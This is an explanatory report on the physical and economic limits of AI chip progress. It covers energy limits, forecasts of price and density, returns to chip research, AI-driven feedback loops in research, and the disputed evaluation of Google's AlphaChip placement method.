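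A switch operating at Landauer's minimum would also be unreliable, because random heat could flip it. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes another one or two orders of magnitude of energy. Subtracting one order of magnitude for the extra erasures and one or two for reliability leaves about 4 or 5 of the 6.9, before counting any energy for the wires.

### How long the room would last

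A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings. The efficiency of AI chips has doubled every 1.6 to 3 years, depending on the study. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed per watt of Nvidia's top GPUs doubled every 1.57 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading GPUs and TPUs, while its 2023 study of machine-learning GPUs gives three.

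| Room for improvement | Doubling every 1.57 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 9 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 200-fold | 12 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 1,000-fold | 16 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 3-million-fold (Landauer's limit) | 34 years | 43 years | 65 years |

Progress at these rates from the H100's release in 2022 would use up the 200-fold room for improvement between 2034 and 2045. The date depends more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the limit. Going from the fastest rate to the slowest delays it by 11 years, while a fivefold error in the limit shifts it by only about four years at the fastest rate and seven at the slowest.

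The fast rate includes a one-time gain from the arrival of 16-bit circuits and tensor cores. At 16 bits, the B300 performs only 1.45 times as many operations per joule as the H100 did three years earlier, an improvement of 13% a year, or a doubling every 5.6 years. At this pace, the remaining 140-fold improvement would take about 40 years. This estimate is based on just two chips, and Nvidia designed the B300 mainly for 4-bit work. Still, the comparison suggests that progress could become slow long before it reaches the physical limit.

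### Why an energy limit is not a cost limit

Ho and colleagues compare the 2023 price of an H100, $30,000, with the cost of the electricity it uses. At 700 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip continuously for five years costs about $3,000. If it needed 200 times less energy for the same work, the combined cost would fall 9%, from $33,000 to just over $30,000. Halving the price of the chip would save 45%.

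Energy efficiency also affects cost indirectly, because a chip limited by heat can perform more operations at once if each uses less energy. But the chip also needs enough transistors to perform them. If density stopped rising, a chip that used a hundredth of the energy per operation would run cooler but would not be a hundred times as fast.

The energy limit sets a minimum cost for computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, which would power about 10²² 16-bit operations at the central CMOS estimate. An H100 running at full speed for five years performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of chip and electricity. The cost could therefore fall about 2,000-fold before electricity alone stopped it. That would require manufacturers to make the hardware that much cheaper, and the energy calculation doesn't show whether they can.

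### Reversible, analog and optical computing

The CMOS limit assumes digital circuits that turn the energy of every switching event into heat. Reversible circuits would avoid most of that loss. They keep enough information to run each step backwards, and they move charge gradually so that it can return to the power supply. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to them because they erase no information. However, according to Ho and colleagues, engineers would have to redesign circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized, and the technique is very hard to build in digital CMOS. Moving charge gradually also makes each circuit slower, so the same work would need more silicon, which isn't worth the energy saved while chips cost ten times as much as their electricity.

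Analog computing represents numbers as continuous voltages or currents instead of bits. One candidate component is the memristor, whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. It could store a number and help calculate with it, which would save the energy of fetching the number from memory. Asterisk reported in 2023 that laboratories had made memristors about one nanometre across but that the technology remained unproven.

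IBM researchers built an experimental optical switch that is a thousand times as fast as a transistor. But the channels that carry light can't be much narrower than its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, so optical circuits take up far more room than electronic ones. In her Asterisk article, Sarah Constantin guessed that computing without transistors could raise speeds anywhere from 5-fold to 1,000-fold, or might never arrive. The laboratory results she cites are for single switches, but a useful processor needs billions of components that factories can make cheaply and reliably.

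### Forecasts of price

Some forecasts about the effects of slower transistor scaling are now old enough to test. In the 25 years before 2017, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew tenfold about every four years. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, found from recent prices that a tenfold gain was taking about twelve years. The underlying study, AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing*, gives 10 to 16 years for the cheapest hardware at 32-bit precision. Grace warned that her sources conflicted badly and called the conclusion tentative.

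She was right that the old pace, equivalent to 78% a year, had ended. None of the later studies of GPU prices found a rate close to that. But progress was faster than her estimate, equivalent to 21% a year. In broad samples of GPUs, 32-bit speed per dollar rose 31–33% a year, or tenfold in about eight years.

A 32-bit measure also left out the change that mattered most to AI, the shift to lower-precision arithmetic. Nvidia introduced tensor cores for 16-bit arithmetic the year Grace published. At her rate, computing per dollar would have risen less than sixfold in the nine years from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300. Epoch AI's figures for those two chips imply a 23-fold to 37-fold increase, depending on whether the GB300 is rated at 8 or 4 bits. The comparison is imperfect because Grace looked for the cheapest hardware of any kind, while the P100 was an expensive data-centre product.

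Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing needed to train it with the computing done by brains and by evolution. To estimate when someone could afford that training, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy about 32% more each year. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, she argued that the decline would level off after about a millionfold improvement on 2020. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports her saying that she had spent relatively little time on the price forecast.

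Cotra's forecast has held up well so far. Her model put computing in 2025 at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. In January 2026 an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour. A user who ran it at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed got about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, and somewhat more in the 2020 dollars that the model uses. Her forecast was therefore too pessimistic by a factor of about two. Her growth rate matches the long record for 32-bit arithmetic but is well below the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for purchases from 2023 to 2025.

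The levelling-off is harder to test. At 32% a year, an improvement of six orders of magnitude would take about 50 years and bring computing to roughly 10²³ operations per dollar. That is ten times as many as a dollar's worth of electricity could power at the central CMOS limit for 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching it would require cheaper electricity, lower precision or a different kind of circuit. At 4 bits, a dollar's worth of electricity could power 1.7 × 10²³ operations, so the assumption is possible. Electricity would then take about 59 cents of every dollar, leaving 41 cents for the chips and everything else.

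### Forecasts of transistor size and speed

Veedrac, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2021 that people were too quick to declare transistor scaling over. According to Epoch AI's summary, Veedrac thought transistor density could still rise 20-fold to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking in three dimensions succeeded. The lower figure came from the chip industry's roadmap, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, compared with about 50 million in Nvidia's GPUs in 2021.

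The H100 reached 98 million transistors per square millimetre a year later, but progress has since fallen well behind that schedule. Looking back after four years, Veedrac found that the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than the best of 2020. The roadmap had delayed its target for one key wiring dimension from 2028 to 2033. Veedrac thought the evidence was consistent with both sides' views but favoured those who thought Moore's law was in trouble, and admitted underestimating how badly SRAM scaling would stall. Ordinary memory did slightly better than expected, doubling in density about once a decade. There was little news of several new kinds of memory that had looked promising in 2021.

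In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch AI built a formal model of when GPUs would stop getting faster. From the records of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, its analysts found that transistor size and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) explained almost all the variation in speed. Without its error terms, the model is

*P(t) = α × F(t)*

*F(t) = max(βt, F_max)*

Here *P* is the logarithm of peak speed in year *t*, and *F* is a feature of the chip. The feature follows its past trend, *βt*, until it reaches a physical limit, *F_max*, and then stays there. The number *α* converts the feature into speed. Transistor size stops falling somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The number of cores keeps growing after that, until each core has the fewest transistors it can work with. The lowest count in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine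 learning had at least 2.4 million.

Epoch AI ran the model a thousand times with different values for the trends and limits. The median run reached the size limit in 2030 and the core limit in 2033. Speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. Epoch AI derives from this a final figure of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, but that is the number of operations one such chip would perform in three years. If the chip cost $10,000, the figure would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

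AMD's MI325X, released in October 2024, is already within the speed range predicted for the plateau, although the forecast dates have not arrived. Epoch AI's later hardware data list it at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia's chips were still below that range, and its Blackwell Ultra of August 2025, at 8 × 10¹³, was slightly slower than the GB200 of the year before.

Nvidia's chips have kept getting faster at low precision, even though their ordinary 32-bit speed appears to have stalled. The Blackwell Ultra generation performs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 4 bits, 175 times its 32-bit speed and 14 times the top of the forecast range. Nvidia put its effort into tensor cores, which Epoch AI had left out of its model. The forecast may still prove right about 32-bit speed, but it gives little guidance on how fast chips can run AI.

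The model's end date also rests on a doubtful measure of size. It extrapolates the names of process nodes, which are labels rather than measurements, towards a limit in real nanometres. Epoch AI defends this by showing that the labels have closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor. But density depends on the spacing between transistors, and in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between gates shrinks only from 48 nanometres at the 3nm node to 38 by 2037. If everything else on the chip shrank by the same proportion, density would rise only about 1.6-fold over that period. On that evidence, density growth could slow well before any part of a transistor shrinks to the width of an atom.

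In a 2023 article, Constantin expected transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030 for two reasons. Heat would start to flip transistors at random once their gates were 4–5 nanometres long, and lithography would reach its finest resolution around 2029. She noted that other materials might allow smaller gates. A team at Tsinghua University claimed to have made a transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate, though making one in a laboratory is far easier than putting billions on a chip.

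She hoped that stacking and new materials would raise density at least tenfold by 2030. TSMC's stated density gains from N3E to A16 multiply to less than 1.3, so a tenfold rise now looks very unlikely without many stacked layers. In her pessimistic scenario, peak speed rose a hundredfold by 2030 and then stopped. Even this requires growth of 78% a year from 2022. At 16 bits, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H100, whereas three years of growth at that rate would have made it 5.6 times as fast. The B300 is seven times as fast if each chip runs at its lowest precision, so chips have kept up with her pessimistic scenario only by using fewer bits.

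Her most striking warning was that memory bandwidth could limit training. She calculated that if bandwidth kept growing 30-fold every twenty years, the computing used to train a model could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, unless training spent far longer moving data. At that pace, she wrote, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, but the name doesn't show how much computing went into training it.

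The calculation used the growth rate of ordinary memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the bandwidth of Nvidia's top GPUs grew almost 30% a year, helped by high-bandwidth memory, a rate that would allow 6-fold growth by 2030 and about 80-fold by 2040. Constantin herself listed ways to fetch data less often, such as FlashAttention, an algorithm that tripled the training speed of one small model. Each GPU also has its own memory, so buying twice as many GPUs doubles the total bandwidth. As long as the links between GPUs are fast enough, the limit she calculated applies to a single chip, not to a whole training run.

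## What more research money and effort buys

The progress behind these forecasts came from research, and chip companies now fund far more of it than they did in the 1970s. Extending the past trend therefore assumes that research will keep growing or become more productive. Economists have measured how much extra research the industry needed to keep doubling transistor counts. Their figures suggest that human researchers will find the old pace increasingly hard to sustain, but that a large increase in research, which AI might provide, could greatly speed up progress.

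### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

*growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort*

For chips, they measure technology by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assume doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. That is growth of 41% a year, or 35% with continuous compounding, which these calculations require.

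"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by the number of researchers that chip research spending could have hired. It adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. It uses incomes instead of consumer prices because a research team of constant size costs more as pay rises.

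On this measure, research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.8% a year, while transistor counts grew no faster than before. A researcher in 2014 added an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971. To keep transistor counts doubling every two years, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the American Economic Review published in 2020.

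### Five doublings for one

Returns to research, written *r*, are the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The input is cumulative because technology builds on all earlier work, so 200 people working for one year count the same as 100 people working for two. If yearly effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, and

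*r = growth of technology ÷ growth of research effort = 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5*

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of about five. The estimate is somewhat lower if chip research was still new in 1971, because cumulative effort would then have grown faster than yearly effort. If research began in 1960 and grew 6.8% a year, cumulative effort rose 34-fold between 1971 and 2014, and *r* is about 4.2.

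Few other fields have an *r* as high as the chip industry's. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an *r* of only about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. Research productivity fell faster in chips (6.8% a year) than in the whole economy (5.3% a year), but only because the chip industry expanded its research so quickly.

The same record supports both a pessimistic and an optimistic view. If people continue to do the research, the industry will need twice as many researchers every decade just to maintain its pace. But transistor counts rose 32-fold with each doubling of research effort, so a technology that multiplied the number of researchers could have a very large effect.

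### If research effort stopped growing

To explain why productivity falls, Bloom and colleagues use a model in which each improvement makes the next one harder:

*growth rate = α × S ÷ A^β*

Here *S* is yearly research effort, *A* is the number of transistors on a chip, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* is 1/*r*, or about 0.2 for chips.

After research effort has grown 6.8% a year for a long time, all past research equals about 15 years of work at the current level (1 ÷ 0.068). If effort then stayed constant, cumulative research would take about 15 years to double. Transistor counts would double five times in those years instead of seven, and by the end they would be doubling every four years instead of every two. The next five doublings would take 29 years.

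With constant effort, transistor counts would rise 14-fold over a decade instead of 32-fold. If effort grew by only 2% a year, growth in transistor counts would eventually settle at about 10% a year, which is a doubling every seven years.

This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles their yearly output. The increase may be smaller if they duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues also test a version in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by only 1.7. In that version, growth takes about 20 years to halve at constant effort. The value of *r* stays the same because it comes from the long-run growth rates.

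The chip industry's research spending may already be growing more slowly. Semiconductor Digest cites data published by the research firm IC Insights in January 2020, which show that the yearly increases have shrunk since the 1980s. Mergers contributed to the slowdown in the last five years of the data. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards) argues that the industry cannot sustain the growth in effort that Moore's law requires, and that this is an important reason why computing power is growing more slowly.

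### What counts as chip research

The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts as chip research. Conglomerates such as Samsung make many other products, and even chip companies do research unrelated to shrinking transistors. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting, some of which use each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors. They estimated a 75-fold rise in effort in a January 2017 draft, eight months before the working paper. The last two columns of the table show the results of the calculations above for each version.

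| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | *r* | Years for progress to halve at constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 | 21 |
| Same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 | 18 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 | 15 |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 | 13 |
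| Draft of January 2017 | 75-fold | 10% | 3.5 | 10 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 | 7 |

The figure for Intel alone is the least informative. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so the 347-fold rise mostly reflects its growth from a small company into a very large one. In the other rows, *r* ranges from 3.5 to 7.2.

In 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published a longer critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They start from the eightfold estimate and halve it, because researchers now also use semiconductors for solar cells, sensors and other products. They then suppose that the most talented people left for software companies, making the average chip researcher a quarter as productive, which cancels the remaining fourfold rise. Finally, they suppose that older, more bureaucratic firms waste half their researchers'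 efforts. Under these assumptions, doubling transistor counts became twice as easy.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and consider it very unlikely that true effort stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors reply by asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They also argue that dividing by wages already allows for declining talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned as an engineer in 1976 only 1.22 times the average graduate's income.

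If the critics are right, *r* is higher than 5. A fourfold rise in effort, for example, would make it about 11. Their argument against the claim that progress is getting harder therefore also strengthens the case that more research would pay off.

Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues assume each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. According to Guzey and colleagues, research productivity would have risen 64,000-fold if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors. This matters for whether ideas are getting harder to find, but much less for the price of computing. Going from one million transistors to two million once halved the cost of a given calculation, but adding a million to a modern chip changes that cost by almost nothing.

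The study also leaves out work in other fields, such as materials science, that contributed to better chips. Bloom and colleagues note that this omission would make chip research look more productive, so it can't explain the measured decline. But it could make *r* misleading as a forecast, because the chip industry might get fewer than five doublings if it doubled its own research while other fields stood still.

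### Whether good ideas are running out

In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay in an OECD volume on AI in science, Kressel of the investment firm Warburg Pincus writes, "Good ideas are not running out." Kressel argues that transistor density has become a poor measure of progress because engineers now improve chips in other ways, such as stacking, closer packaging and optical links.

His essay doesn't really contradict the economists. He reports that the industry expects density to double over the next ten years instead of every two, and that the cost of making a transistor has started to rise. He lists promising ideas but doesn't say how many researchers each one takes, so he can't show that progress requires no more effort than before. He also worries that a field that seems finished won't attract the best students.

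In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to American firms of every kind from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research typically got 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, it got 4.8% more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. They conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas has held back economic growth.

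The study covers the whole economy, though, and chip companies are only a small part of it. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s, so the results are weak evidence about chips. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others could be getting harder to find.

For chips, it may not matter much whether new ideas have become harder to find or each idea improves a chip less. Either way, the industry has to do more research for every doubling. The value of *r* covers both possibilities because it compares research effort directly with the resulting technology.

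### Three feedback loops

Progress has not accelerated so far despite an *r* of 5, because better chips didn't automatically produce more researchers. The number of researchers depended on company budgets and on how many people had the skills. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what would change if AI systems did the research. Better chips could then run more AI researchers, which would design still better chips. Forethought published both this paper and the calculation based on Landauer's limit, and describes both as rough research notes.

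Such a loop speeds up only if *r* is above 1. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the performance of chips, and cumulative research has just doubled. Doubling it again takes twice as much work as the first doubling. If *r* is 1, there are now twice as many researchers, so the second doubling takes as long as the first. If *r* is 4, there are 16 times as many, and it takes an eighth of the time. If *r* is 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many, and it takes 1.4 times as long.

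In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the same authors describe three such loops:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | *r* | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 1 | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines | About 4 | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | 65% |
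| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Above 1 | Years to build a factory | 80% |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip research later. Much of the knowledge about chips passes between specialists outside the AI companies, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the software and chip technology loops together and at 90% for all three loops. These percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

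Davidson and colleagues reach an *r* of 4 for chip technology in several steps:

1. They start from about 5, citing Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023. This figure measures operations per dollar and is almost the same as the figure for transistor counts.
2. They reduce it to 3. The original estimate reflects growth in every research input, including laboratories and equipment, but AI would replace only the thinking. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, and 60% of 5 is 3.
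3. They double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. Davidson had estimated that doubling the computing used in training at least doubles what a model achieves per operation when it runs. Twice the hardware would therefore provide four times the research labour.
4. They lower it to about 4 because researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

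They then allow for expert warnings about physical limits but still consider *r* "comfortably above 1". Without the doubling in the third step, *r* would still be about 2. The conclusion also depends little on how one counts chip research, since even the 75-fold rise in the early draft gives 3.5 for all inputs and 2.1 for thinking alone. The more serious doubts are whether the old returns still apply and whether thinking can make up for a lack of equipment.

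### Returns since shrinkage slowed

The estimate of *r* = 5 uses data that end in 2014 and cover the decades when transistor scaling worked best. Repeating the calculation with newer measures of progress shows how much that matters, assuming research effort still grows 6.8% a year. The density figures come from TSMC's stated gains between N5 and N2P, spread over roughly five years. The cost figure combines those gains with reported wafer prices.

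| Measure of progress | Growth per year, compounded continuously | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per dollar, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 34% | 5.0 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 29% | 4.2 |
| Density of logic circuits, N5 to N2P | 13% | 1.9 |
| Density of a mixed chip, N5 to N2P | 8% | 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, top Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 5% | 0.8 |
| Transistors per dollar, mixed chip, N5 to N2P | −5% | Below 0 |

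Speed per dollar seems to support the original estimate, but the 16-bit figure includes one-off gains from shorter numbers and tensor cores. Density gives a much lower value. For a mixed chip, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.7 if only thinking increases, and rises to 1.4 if better chips also double what each model can do. Whether the loop accelerates then depends entirely on that doubling, one of the least certain steps in the argument.

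These values are rough because the growth of research effort since 2014 is an assumption. If effort grew half as fast as assumed, every positive value in the table would double. Density could also recover if researchers found a good way to stack transistors. Even so, Davidson and colleagues' cut from 6 to 4 for declining returns looks small if density is the right measure, since returns on that measure have fallen by about three-quarters.

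Physical limits would also reduce *r*, and the higher *r* is, the sooner chips would approach them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the current type of chip can improve about a hundredfold, which is 6.6 doublings. If *r* stayed at 4, chips would reach that limit once cumulative research had roughly tripled. In practice *r* would fall as chips approached the limit, so acceleration within the current technology might be brief. Further improvement would require a different kind of computing, and past returns on shrinking transistors don't show how productive research on it would be.

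### Laboratories, factories and time

Multiplying *r* by 0.6 assumes that more thinking always makes up for missing equipment at the same rate. A chip researcher with an idea for a new transistor has to make test wafers, measure them and try again. If millions of AI researchers share the laboratories that exist now, most of them may have to wait to run their tests.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with a parameter called *ρ* (rho). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's own model sets it at −0.5, which he considers typical of similar cases in economics. With thinking making up 60% of the inputs at the start, the formula is

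*research input = (0.6 × C^ρ + 0.4 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

where *C* is the amount of thinking, *E* is the amount of equipment, and both start at 1. When *ρ* is close to zero, the formula turns into the constant rate of substitution that the step from 5 to 3 assumes. When it is −0.5, a lack of equipment increasingly holds back the whole effort:

| Increase in thinking, with equipment fixed | Increase in research input, constant rate of substitution | Increase in research input, *ρ* = −0.5 |
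|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 100-fold | 16-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.3-fold |

At first the two assumptions give nearly the same results, so past data can't easily show which is right. But if there is a bottleneck, even unlimited thinking would make chip research only about six times as fast unless laboratories expanded too. Davidson's report acknowledges a similar limit for the economy, where unlimited thinking would raise output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stayed the same.

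The loop would stop accelerating before it reached that ceiling. At the start, 1% more thinking raises research input by 0.6%. Once thinking has grown 70-fold, another 1% adds only 0.15%, so an *r* that began at 4 would have fallen to 1. An increase of that size could come quickly. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Davidson's work, a tenth of the computing power used to train the first AI able to do any cognitive task could run 100 million copies of it.

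Companies would presumably buy more equipment, since research this productive would justify the expense. Expanding laboratories takes money and time, but it doesn't require AI to do any physical work. Later, robots might also build laboratories and factories, which is the chip production loop. Astral Codex Ten also experimented with an interactive version of Davidson's model. Changing the bottleneck or the penalty for working in parallel alone removed the rapid acceleration only at values that seemed inconsistent with real economies. But switching the whole model to its "conservative" settings also removed it.

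Some research also needs much less equipment. Engineers can design and simulate a new circuit on computers and have a factory start making it within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues. A better lithography machine takes far longer, because ASML has to build it and a chip factory has to install it. An AI that sped up only design would bring results sooner, but its designs would still have to use transistors that existing factories can make.

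A new chip design helps AI research only after factories have produced it in large numbers. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that making as many AI chips as already exist takes about a year. Suppose a breakthrough doubled the speed of every chip made from tomorrow, at no extra cost. After a year, total computing power would be three times today's level, compared with twice today's level without the breakthrough. The breakthrough would therefore have increased the number of AI researchers that could be run on the available chips by only 50%.

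Davidson and colleagues expect these delays to shorten as AI improves, and they note that developers could reserve a larger share of new chips for the most advanced models. In one of the three scenarios they find fairly plausible, automated software and chip research together aren't enough to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only gradually as robots build more factories.

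## Trials of automated chip design

The chip technology loop depends on AI doing the work of chip designers. Developers have been testing whether it can since about 2020. Early programs each handled a single design task. The latest are agents, which are language models that write code, run design tools and act on the results. Some can turn a page of requirements into a layout.

### What ordinary design software does

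Engineers begin designing a chip by choosing its architecture, which sets what units the chip will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They then describe the logic in a language such as Verilog, stating what each circuit should do in every clock cycle. During verification, they test whether this description behaves as intended. Software then turns the description into a list of logic gates (synthesis), gives each gate a position (placement) and connects the gates with wires (routing). Sign-off is the final round of checks before tape-out, when the company sends the design to the factory.

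| Step | What ordinary software does | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulates proposed designs | Choose the units, memory and connections |
| Logic description | Checks the code for errors | Write the code |
| Verification | Runs tests and compares results with a reference model | Decide what to test, write the tests, trace faults |
| Synthesis, placement and routing | Nearly all of the work | Choose settings, arrange large blocks, change the logic if signals arrive late |
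| Sign-off | Checks timing, power and the factory's layout rules | Fix violations and approve the design |

Much of the later work is already automatic, as in the test procedure in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). One commercial program from the design-software company Cadence converts the logic into gates. Another places the gates, distributes the clock signal, routes the wires and improves the result. It then reports the chip's area and power use and any signals that arrive too late.

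Verification needs far more human work than layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that estimates often put it at over half of total design spending. Even a perfect layout program would therefore leave most design costs in place.

### Google's placement method

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* for placing macros, the large ready-made blocks on a chip, most of which are memory. They wrote that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the method AlphaChip.

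AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid, and a neural network puts the macros on it one at a time. Another algorithm then spreads clusters of small cells around them, and the program scores the complete layout. In the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, the score was

*proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion*

The network learns to produce layouts with a lower proxy cost through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It gets no score until every macro is in place, which makes it hard to determine which decisions were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing many attempts to learn. Google addresses this by pre-training the network on earlier chips before it starts on a new one.

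AlphaChip performs only one step of chip design, but news reports often describe it as designing chips in hours instead of months or years (for example, Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares*, 2026). In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, human experts also took less than 12 hours to place the macros on each design, though these designs were much smaller than a whole AI chip.

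### The challenge and Google's reply

Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial program from Cadence and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, moves blocks at random and keeps the changes that improve the score. Early on it also accepts some harmful changes, which helps it escape from mediocre layouts. The group ran 80 copies at once and periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best.

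Their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros on a 45nm process, were:

| Method | Total wire length | Power | Total delay of late signals | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 3,013 ns | 896 |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 322 ns | – |
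| Cadence's commercial program | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 356 ns | 2.6 |

AlphaChip used 43% more wire and 3% more power than the commercial program. The full study covered three designs, each on three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip did better on late signals in six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases.

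The study also found that, among 30 AlphaChip layouts of one processor, those with a lower proxy cost tended to have shorter wires. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between proxy cost and the total delay of late signals was only 0.09. A network can therefore get better at lowering the proxy cost, the task Google trained it for, without producing a faster chip.

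AlphaChip's heavy use of computing matters less than it appears to in the table. At the cloud prices in the study, the BlackParrot run would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for simulated annealing. A company that sells a chip in large numbers would willingly pay the difference for a slightly better layout.

Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) disputed an earlier version of the study in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that it had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early, and used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many programs to collect experience. They also said its test designs did not represent modern chips.

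Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work and reached the same conclusion. A journal accepted the new version, which is the source of the table above, after peer review in December 2025. They started from the network that Google had released in August 2024, already trained on 20 blocks from its TPUs. They raised the number of experience collectors from 26 to 256, doubled the length of training and added designs for 7nm processes. Google had used twice as many collectors (512) and GPUs (16 rather than 8), but Cheng and colleagues cite Google's own researchers for the view that the remaining differences affect speed more than quality.

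Pre-training did help in one case, a 7nm design with 532 macros. Training from scratch failed on it, while Google's pre-trained network learned to produce usable layouts. Simulated annealing still got better results with far less computation.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, had also criticised the *Nature* paper in a 2024 review in *Communications of the ACM*. He compared the paper with the first study by Cheng's group and with an unpublished internal Google study that claimed well-implemented simulated annealing did better. Goldie and colleagues complained that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished study.

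The dispute continues partly because outsiders can't repeat the original experiment. According to Cheng and colleagues, Google had not fully released its data and code by November 2025, and no independent group had published a successful reproduction. But Google has used AlphaChip in products. Ricursive Intelligence (2026), which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after leaving Google, says that four generations of TPUs used it, while Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* says three. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, still cited it as a success at a conference in March 2026.

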